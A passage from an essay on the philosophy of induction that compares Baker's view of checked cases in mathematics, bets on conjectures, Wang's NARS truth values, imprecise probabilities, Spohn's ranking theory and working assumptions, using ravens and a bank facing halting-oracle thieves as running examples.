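In *Is There A Problem Of Induction For Mathematics?* (2007), Baker argued that checking cases gives no support to a conjecture about all numbers. Every number we can check is small compared with almost all others, and size is known to affect the properties of numbers. Primes and squares, for instance, become rarer as numbers get larger. The checked cases are therefore a biased sample from an infinite population.

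Critics replied that the ravens we observe are also a biased sample, since they all live near us in space and time. Baker answered that we have no reason to think distance from us changes how physical things behave, but we know that size matters for numbers. Another objection was more damaging. Baker had defined "minute" numbers as those that people can write in decimal notation with ordinary exponents, and had offered one possible example of a pattern that holds for all of them and then fails. The example was the sign of π(x) − li(x), assuming that the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about primes, is false. The philosopher D'Alessandro pointed out that mathematicians have since proved, without that assumption, that an exception occurs by about 10³¹⁶, which is itself a minute number.

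Baker now accepts that the sample is biased but thinks the bias makes the support stronger. If 1,000 professional athletes all stay within a supposed limit of human strength, that is better evidence for the limit than if 1,000 randomly chosen people do. Similarly, the numbers up to 1,000 include an unusual variety of special cases. The number 2 is the only even prime and the only positive even number that Goldbach's conjecture has to exclude. The only square Fibonacci numbers are 0, 1 and 144.

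This reply works for conjectures that would fail because of some special property of a number. It doesn't help with Mertens's conjecture or the conjecture about π(x) and li(x), which fail because of totals that build up over an enormous range. Baker's own opening example, which George Pólya proposed in 1919, is of this second kind. Pólya conjectured that, up to any number above 1, at least half of the whole numbers have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. He had checked this up to 1,500, but the first exception is 906,150,257, so checking small numbers was not a severe test.

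Total scepticism about checked cases is also hard to reconcile with how mathematicians work. Gowers (2023) explains that judging which unproved statements are likely to be true is a fundamental part of research, because looking for a proof takes so much time. Baker adds that if two conjectures are otherwise equally promising, but one has been checked for 1,000 numbers and the other for only a handful, it makes sense to try to prove the first. Paseau (2023), in *Non-deductive Justification in Mathematics*, likewise defends evidence that falls short of proof. The likelihood ratio is compatible with both positions, because checked cases can support a conjecture a great deal or hardly at all, depending on where we would expect a counterexample if the conjecture were false.

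### Bets that a proof can settle

Unlike a ticket on an exceptionless law, a ticket on Goldbach's conjecture can pay, but only if somebody proves the conjecture, so its price reflects the probability of a proof rather than the probability that the conjecture is true. Pruss (2018) observes that checked cases strongly support the truth of Goldbach's conjecture but give much less support to the claim that it is provable. Suppose someone is 99 per cent sure that the conjecture is true and gives it an 80 per cent chance of eventually being proved if it is true. She should pay about 0.79 for a ticket that pays 1 if it is proved. If further checks make her 99.9 per cent sure that it is true, the price rises only to about 0.80. A ticket against the conjecture would be worth at most 0.01, so the two prices add up to about 0.80, and the remaining 0.20 is the probability that neither ticket ever pays.

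Proof can also settle a bet against a conjecture when observation can't. A bet against Mertens's conjecture would have paid out in 1985, when the conjecture was disproved, although nobody has found a specific counterexample. To win a bet against "all ravens are black", by contrast, someone has to find a raven that isn't black.

Some conjectures get settled, so we can score the probabilities that people gave them. Under log loss, someone who gave Goldbach's conjecture 98 per cent would lose about 0.03 bits if a proof appeared and 5.6 bits if a counterexample did. One result is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, but a record of many might be stronger evidence. Even so, MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, models fair bets on unproved statements and finds that these bets remain partly subjective. Mathematicians also tend to settle the easier conjectures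 first, so a forecaster with a good record may do worse on the ones that stay open.

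## Belief without probability

People often believe a claim about the whole world without giving it a probability. A physicist may assume that the laws of nature are computable, build theories on that assumption, and drop it if the theories stop working. Such a belief can still be reasonable if evidence could lead someone to abandon it. It is more useful if it also guides action when something is at stake.

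Suppose a bank must decide whether to protect itself against thieves with a halting oracle. An oracle that answered quickly could break most ciphers. "Does some key beginning with 0 turn this message into readable text?" is a halting question, because a program can try all such keys and stop only if one works. Further questions would reveal the rest of the key one bit at a time. The bank could protect itself with one-time pads, which are random keys as long as the message. No computation can break them. Suppose switching to them costs 1 million dollars, and thieves with an oracle would otherwise steal 1 billion. If the bank has a probability for such a theft, it should switch when that probability is above 1 in 1,000. If it has no probability, it needs some other rule for deciding.

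### Truth as a summary of experience

The computer scientist Pei Wang has been developing NARS, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, since the early 1990s. Ben Goertzel recommended it in his reply to the story about aliens selling halting oracles. In *A Unified Model of Reasoning and Learning*, Wang (2021) explains that "non-axiomatic" means new experience can challenge any belief in the system. NARS has limited memory and time, and must accept new information even when that information contradicts its existing beliefs.

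In standard logic, a sentence is true if it matches a model, a complete and consistent description of the relevant part of the world. Wang (2004), in *Experience-Grounded Semantics*, argues that a system like NARS has no such description to consult, so its truth values should summarise its experience instead. He argues that the system can compare its sentences with the world only through more experience, though he doesn't deny that the world exists independently of the system.

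A basic statement in NARS has the form "ravens are black things". A black raven is positive evidence for it, a raven of another colour is negative evidence, and things that are not ravens don't count. Properties count too. Each known property of black things is positive evidence if ravens share it and negative evidence if they don't. If w is the total amount of evidence and w⁺ is the positive part, the truth value consists of a frequency f and a confidence c:

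f = w⁺/w

c = w/(w + k)

Here k is a positive constant, normally 1. Confidence compares the evidence the system has now with what it will have after k more units arrive. *Confidence as Higher-Order Uncertainty* (Wang, 2001) uses crows to show why frequency alone isn't enough. One black crow and 10,000 black crows both give a frequency of 1, but one white crow would halve the first frequency and barely change the second.

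When NARS has to choose between options, it combines the two numbers into a betting rate:

e = c(f − 1/2) + 1/2 = (w⁺ + k/2)/(w + k).

With k = 1 and only ravens as evidence, the numbers develop as follows.

| Ravens seen | Frequency | Confidence | Betting rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | undefined | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 black | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 black | 1 | 0.9990 | 0.9995 |
| 1,000 black, 1 white | 0.9990 | 0.9990 | 0.9985 |

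A white raven refutes the strict law that all ravens are black, but it hardly changes the truth value NARS gives that generalisation. This is an advantage for most everyday generalisations, which are worth keeping despite their exceptions.

NARS also combines evidence from separate sources by adding their counts, so the larger sample has more influence. If one source records ten crows, nine of them black, and another records four, three of them black, the total is twelve black crows out of fourteen. This gives a frequency of 6/7 and a confidence of 14/15.

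NARS also avoids the raven paradox. "Ravens are black" and "things that are not black are not ravens" have the same negative evidence but different positive evidence, so a white sock supports only the second. In Hintikka's system, the sock supported the law about ravens as much as another raven did. The drawback of NARS's approach is that two statements with the same exceptions can have different truth values.

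### What the summary leaves out

*Evidence and Uncertainty*, a set of lecture notes on NARS, discusses whether "ravens are black" means that all ravens are black or that the next one is. NARS's two numbers fit the second meaning much better. They can be very high even when a generalisation has a known exception, as can Carnap's instance confirmation.

The betting rates even imply that the strict law is almost certainly false. Suppose NARS has seen 1,000 black ravens and offers bets on the next million at these rates, updating after each raven. A gambler who starts with 3 cents and stakes everything on black each time will have about a dollar if all million are black, so the price of a one-dollar bet on the whole run is about 3 cents. That price falls towards zero as the run gets longer, as it did under Laplace's rule.

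High confidence means that a little more evidence can't change the frequency much, not that exceptions are unlikely. Mathematicians have found no exceptions up to 10¹⁴ to the conjecture that π(x) is always below li(x). If NARS counted each checked number as evidence, it would give this conjecture a frequency of 1 and a confidence within about 10⁻¹⁴ of 1, though the conjecture is false. NARS wouldn't normally count cases this way, because Wang treats mathematics as a matter of conventions and their consequences. But a generalisation about nature could also fail after that many confirming cases.

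Wang thinks Hume and Popper showed only that no inductive logic can guarantee conclusions about an independent world. A logic whose conclusions correctly summarise past evidence is still possible. This seems right, but somebody who bets on the summary relies on the future resembling the past. Wang accepts this and calls it adaptation, which he considers rational if the environment is fairly stable.

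### Evidence for a claim with no instances

NARS can't count computable universes, because its experience contains no collection of universes to check. Any evidence for "the universe is computable" has to come through other beliefs, and the inference rules allow this in at least two ways.

One argument starts from parts of the universe. Suppose NARS has examined 1,000 physical systems, such as pendulums and planets, and classed them all as computable. "Physical systems are computable" then has a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.999. Suppose also that "the universe is a physical system" has a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.9. When both frequencies are 1, the deduction rule multiplies the confidences, so "the universe is computable" gets a frequency of 1, a confidence of about 0.90, and a betting rate of 0.95.

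Both premises are doubtful. Nobody has observed that a pendulum is computable, since no finite record of its swings could settle that. People only have a computable theory that fits the record. A whole can also lack a property that all its parts have. For example, every finite stretch of coin tosses is computable, so a system that reasoned from the parts to the whole would be confident that an endless sequence of tosses is computable too, which is almost certainly false.

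The other route is abduction, which is reasoning from a shared property. Suppose NARS believes that computable systems follow the same laws everywhere and that the universe does too, each with a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.9. Wang's rule for abduction counts these beliefs as 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 units of positive evidence that the universe is computable. That claim then has a confidence of 0.81/1.81, or about 0.45, and a betting rate of about 0.72.

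But a universe that contained a halting oracle could also follow the same laws everywhere, so the same rule gives "the universe is uncomputable" a betting rate of 0.72 too. A system that posted both rates would pay 1.45 for two tickets, only one of which could ever pay out, and the payout is 1. Bayes's rule avoids this mistake because a property that both hypotheses predict equally well leaves their odds unchanged.

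Wang accepts that the truth values in NARS don't form a consistent probability distribution, because each statement has its own body of evidence. Any reasoner with limited time will overlook some inconsistencies. The market in logical induction also has inconsistent prices for a while, but no trader of the permitted kind can keep exploiting them forever. Wang's rules have no comparable guarantee.

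Evidence can always overturn an empirical belief in NARS, since the belief's confidence never reaches 1. The system also guides action, though sometimes badly. If it has no evidence about thieves with halting oracles, its betting rate for the theft is 1/2, so the bank should be willing to pay up to 500 million dollars for protection. The bank would have to pay as much for protection against any other equally large danger it knew nothing about. This is the principle of indifference again, and Peirce's objection about the colour of hair on Saturn applies.

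### Wang's case against Bayesian priors

In *Belief Revision in Probability Theory* (2013, first presented in 1993), Wang distinguishes the background knowledge behind a prior from the evidence that can later change it. Background knowledge can include statistics, rough estimates and facts about things the prior doesn't mention. Bayes's rule can use new evidence only if it is a definite yes or no, the prior already covers it, and its prior probability is above zero. So information that would have influenced the prior if it had arrived earlier may be impossible to add later.

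Richard Jeffrey generalised Bayes's rule to accept uncertain evidence, such as "this claim now has a probability of 0.7". In *The limitation of Bayesianism*, Wang (2004) objects that Jeffrey's rule replaces the old probability of the claim instead of combining it with the new one. Suppose one estimate comes from a large survey and the other from a few examples. The combined estimate should be closer to the survey's, but the two probabilities alone don't show which one came from the survey. Wang concludes that a system that needs to revise its beliefs must store more than a single probability for each belief.

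A Bayesian can answer that the probabilities of other claims already contain the extra information. For example, two people might start with the same even spread of probability over the possible biases of a coin. If one then sees 5 heads in 10 tosses and the other sees 500 in 1,000, both give the next toss a 1/2 chance of heads. After three more heads, the first person's probability rises to 0.6 and the second's only to about 0.501, because their spreads reflect how much evidence each already had. De Finetti's theorem shows that this doesn't require a "real" bias, which Wang wanted to avoid.

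Wang's own formula is also close to a prior, although *PLN and NARS* (2024) describes NARS as generalising from experience without unwarranted assumptions such as prior probability distributions. The betting rate is the same as Carnap's rule for the next case with γ = 1/2 and λ = k, and with k = 2 it is Laplace's rule. Wang notes the resemblance and replies that his formula refers only to available evidence, but a Bayesian with the corresponding prior would make exactly the same bets on ravens. Wang calls k a "personality parameter" that has no best value, which is much what a subjective Bayesian would say about a prior.

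Wang's point about what a prior covers is harder to answer. Michaud (2025) asked him about it on a mailing list in *Attempt to overcome difficulties with implicit knowledge in Bayesian updates?*, and Wang replied that if a die turned out to have a seventh outcome, the old distribution couldn't easily be patched and the probabilities would need redefining. Another participant, Christopher Hong, partly disagreed, because the possible inputs in computer vision are always combinations of position, colour and time, and most new things combine familiar parts. Wang answered that English vocabulary isn't fixed even though the alphabet is, and that decisions depend on words and other patterns.

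In principle, the Solomonoff prior avoids this objection, because every new word is a string of old letters and every finite string has a positive probability. But it gives zero probability to the list of all halting answers, so the AI in Dai's story illustrates Wang's complaint about zero priors.

NARS would accept the aliens' box, I think too easily. After 30 checked answers, "the box's answers are correct" would have a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 30/31, or about 0.97. These values would be the same whether the questions were routine ones, whose answers a short program could imitate, or ones chosen so that it couldn't. The person who gave real oracles a prior of one in a billion could distinguish the two cases, but only because she had already thought of halting oracles.

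### Sets of priors

Someone who finds every exact prior arbitrary can use a set of priors, like the credal sets in infra-Bayesianism, and update each one by Bayes's rule. This approach is called imprecise probability, and Weisberg's *Varieties of Bayesianism* treats such indeterminate probabilities as an alternative to the standard Bayesian machinery. The statistician Peter Walley interprets the lowest and highest probabilities in the set as betting rates. If a ticket pays $1 when the claim is true, a person will pay no more than the lowest probability, in dollars, to buy it and will sell it for no less than the highest.

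It may seem that complete ignorance should mean including every prior, so that the probability ranges from 0 to 1. But then the person can never learn anything. Suppose that the evidence favours the two-state machine over the coin by a likelihood ratio of L. To end with a probability of p for the machine, it is enough to start with odds of

p/(1 − p) × 1/L.

For any p between 0 and 1, the set contains a prior that gives the claim probability p. If L is 1,000, a prior of about 0.001 per cent leads to a posterior of 1 per cent, and a prior of 9 per cent leads to 99 per cent. If L is a billion, smaller priors lead to the same posteriors. However strong the evidence, the posteriors range from 0 to 1. The range for reading A also never narrows, because its probability depends on those of the individual programs.

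The remedy is to leave out extreme priors. If the machine's prior lies between one in a million and one half, twenty alternating symbols raise the lowest probability to about 0.51 and the highest to 0.999999. The evidence now has an effect, but somebody has to choose the two limits. That choice reflects an opinion about the machine, although a less exact one than a single prior.

Walley found a set of priors that starts out ignorant about the next observation and still learns. The lowest and highest probabilities that the next raven is black are

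w⁺/(w + k) and (w⁺ + k)/(w + k).

Wang points out that NARS contains the same interval, as the range the frequency must stay within while k more units of evidence arrive. Before any observation, Walley's range for the probability that the next raven is black runs from 0 to 1. After 1,000 black ravens and with k = 1, it runs from 0.999 to 1. But every prior in Walley's set spreads its probability smoothly over the possible proportions of black ravens, and so gives zero probability to the law that every raven in an endless series is black.

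A range of 0 to 1 is little help to the bank. If the bank judges each option by its worst expected result, as Kosoy's infra-Bayesian agent does, it should switch to one-time pads at any price below a billion dollars. A more permissive rule allows any option that is best under at least one prior in the set. Switching is best if the probability of theft is above 1 in 1,000, and keeping the old ciphers is best if it is below, so this rule allows both. A narrower range would settle the choice if it lay entirely above or below 1 in 1,000.

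### Ranks of disbelief

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn proposed ranking theory in the 1980s to describe beliefs that people hold firmly but can give up. Each possibility has a rank, a whole number that measures how strongly a person disbelieves it. Rank 0 means no disbelief, and at least one possibility must have that rank. The rank of a claim is the lowest rank among the possibilities in which it is true. A person believes a claim if its denial has a rank above 0, and the higher that rank, the firmer the belief.

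This allows a person to believe a universal law even if it covers infinitely many things. Suppose that, for every raven, the claim that it is not black has a rank of at least 2. "Some raven is not black" is true whenever at least one of those claims is true, so its rank is the lowest of theirs, which is also at least 2. The person therefore believes that all ravens are black. Ranks don't add up as the small doubts under Laplace's rule do, so the person can believe the law without first giving it a special share of probability.

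To take account of evidence, we add to each hypothesis's rank how surprising the evidence would be if that hypothesis were true, then subtract the same number from all the ranks so that the lowest is 0 again. Suppose somebody believes the law about ravens with firmness 3, and a bird-watcher reports a white raven. If the law is true, the report must be mistaken, which has a rank of 2. If the law is false, the report is no surprise. The law's rank rises from 0 to 2, and its denial's rank stays at 3. After subtracting 2 from both, the person still believes the law, but only with firmness 1. A second, independent report raises the law's rank to 2 again, while its denial's rank stays at 1. After subtracting 1 from both, the person disbelieves the law. If both bird-watchers turn out to have seen the same painted raven, the reports no longer count and the belief can return.

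On a more familiar approach, a person believes whatever has a high enough probability. This can produce odd changes of mind. Suppose the threshold is 60 per cent, and a person gives 20 per cent to p and q both being true, 40 per cent to p alone and 40 per cent to q alone. She believes p and she believes q. If she then learns that p is true, which she already believed, the probability that q is false rises to 67 per cent, so she now believes that q is false. Such reversals never happen with ranks, but with probabilities, according to *Belief Revision from Probability* (2023), they are impossible only if the threshold is above about 62 per cent.

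Ranks work less well for reading A. Suppose a person lists the computable sequences from simplest to most complex, gives them ranks 0, 1, 2 and so on, and gives every uncomputable sequence a rank of 1,000. At first she firmly believes that the observations are computable. Once the observations have ruled out the first 1,001 sequences on her list, she believes the opposite, and nothing she sees later can change her mind back. If the true sequence is the 2,000th on the list, she will be wrong from then on.

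Giving the uncomputable sequences different finite ranks doesn't solve the problem. She would still settle on "no" for every uncomputable sequence, and the argument about an opponent who chooses the data shows that no method can do this without also settling on "no" for some computable one. Spohn's original theory allows infinite ranks, so she could rank all the uncomputable sequences above all the computable ones. But then no observation could make her give up her belief.

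Ranks also don't determine what the bank should do. If it disbelieves in thieves with oracles to rank 3, it must still weigh a cost of 1 million against a loss of 1 billion. If each rank makes a possibility ten times less probable, rank 3 means 1 in 1,000, which is exactly the break-even point. If the factor is a hundred, rank 3 means 1 in a million, and the bank should not spend the 1 million. The bank can decide once it has chosen a factor, but choosing one turns the rank into a probability.

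### Adopting a claim because it is useful

Someone can also adopt "the world is computable" as a working assumption, without believing it. Carnap's 1950 essay *Empiricism, Semantics, and Ontology* describes choices of this kind about linguistic frameworks. A framework is a way of speaking about some kind of thing, such as numbers, with rules for settling questions about them. Within the framework of numbers, "Is there a prime above 100?" has a definite answer. Carnap thought "Do numbers really exist?" has no answer unless it means "Should we adopt this framework?", a practical question whose answer depends on whether the framework is simple and fruitful.

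"Is the universe really a computation?" could be partly a question of the same sort. Physicists who describe every state as a string of symbols and every law as a program have adopted a framework, which they can change if another works better. Szudzik's choice to label the possible states of the universe with whole numbers is arguably also a choice of framework, but his further claim that a program can decide which numbers label possible states could be false. The American philosopher W. V. Quine objected to Carnap that there is no sharp line between changing a language and changing a theory. If the aliens' box kept giving right answers, physicists might describe their response as either kind of change.

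Popper thought that every law has a probability of zero, so he needed another account of why scientists keep working with sweeping ideas. He used the term "metaphysical research programme" for an idea that nobody can test but that suggests testable theories. His examples included atomism, which guided scientists for centuries before anyone could test it. In a 1958 essay he argued that people can still discuss an untestable theory rationally by asking which problem it is meant to solve, whether it solves that problem better than its rivals, and whether it is fruitful.

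Determinism was one of the untestable theories Popper discussed, and reading A is similar. People have drawn testable hypotheses from it, such as Schmidhuber's idea that a short program produces radioactive decays. If such a hypothesis fails, reading A could still be true, because another program might be responsible. Imre Lakatos, who developed Popper's idea further, gave a rule for when to give up on a research programme. A programme is degenerating if its supporters keep adjusting it to explain away failures and it no longer leads to successful new predictions. Lakatos set no deadline, because a degenerating programme may recover, so evidence can lead people to abandon a programme without ever showing that it was wrong.

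The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi describe a more exact procedure in *Philosophy and the Practice of Bayesian Statistics* (2013). They fit a model using priors and Bayes's rule, then simulate new data from the fitted model and compare them with the real data. If the two differ in a way that matters, they change the model. They don't think the numbers from Bayes's rule measure how likely a model is to be true, because they expect all their models to be false.

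Suppose the model is a coin of unknown bias and the data are 100 symbols that alternate perfectly, 010101 and so on. Half of them are 1s, so Bayes's rule gives a bias close to one half. That calculation doesn't reveal a problem, because the order of the symbols doesn't affect it. But sequences simulated from the fitted model switch between 0 and 1 about 49 times on average, while the actual data switch 99 times. A statistician can therefore reject the coin before thinking of the two-state machine. This partly answers Wang, because people can enlarge the set of hypotheses when they see that none of them fits.

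The check could also have helped with the aliens' box. A designer who chose the Solomonoff prior only as a working assumption could compare the box's record with the predictions of the AI's hypotheses, see that these predictions did no better than guessing on the chosen questions, and give the AI a wider prior. The AI can't do this itself with Bayes's rule alone.

Such checks apply to particular models, and reading A is not a particular model. When a computable model fails, a statistician replaces it with another, which is usually computable too because she needs a computer to fit it. Her success with such models is therefore only weak evidence that the world is computable.

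A working assumption can also mislead the bank. If it assumes that nobody has a halting oracle, it will keep its old ciphers however cheap protection becomes and however much it could lose. It could drop the assumption for this one decision, but then it would need to judge how likely the theft is. It could estimate the probability of an ordinary bank robbery from a model fitted to past robberies, but this kind of theft has never happened, so there would be no data to fit or check a model against until after the first one.
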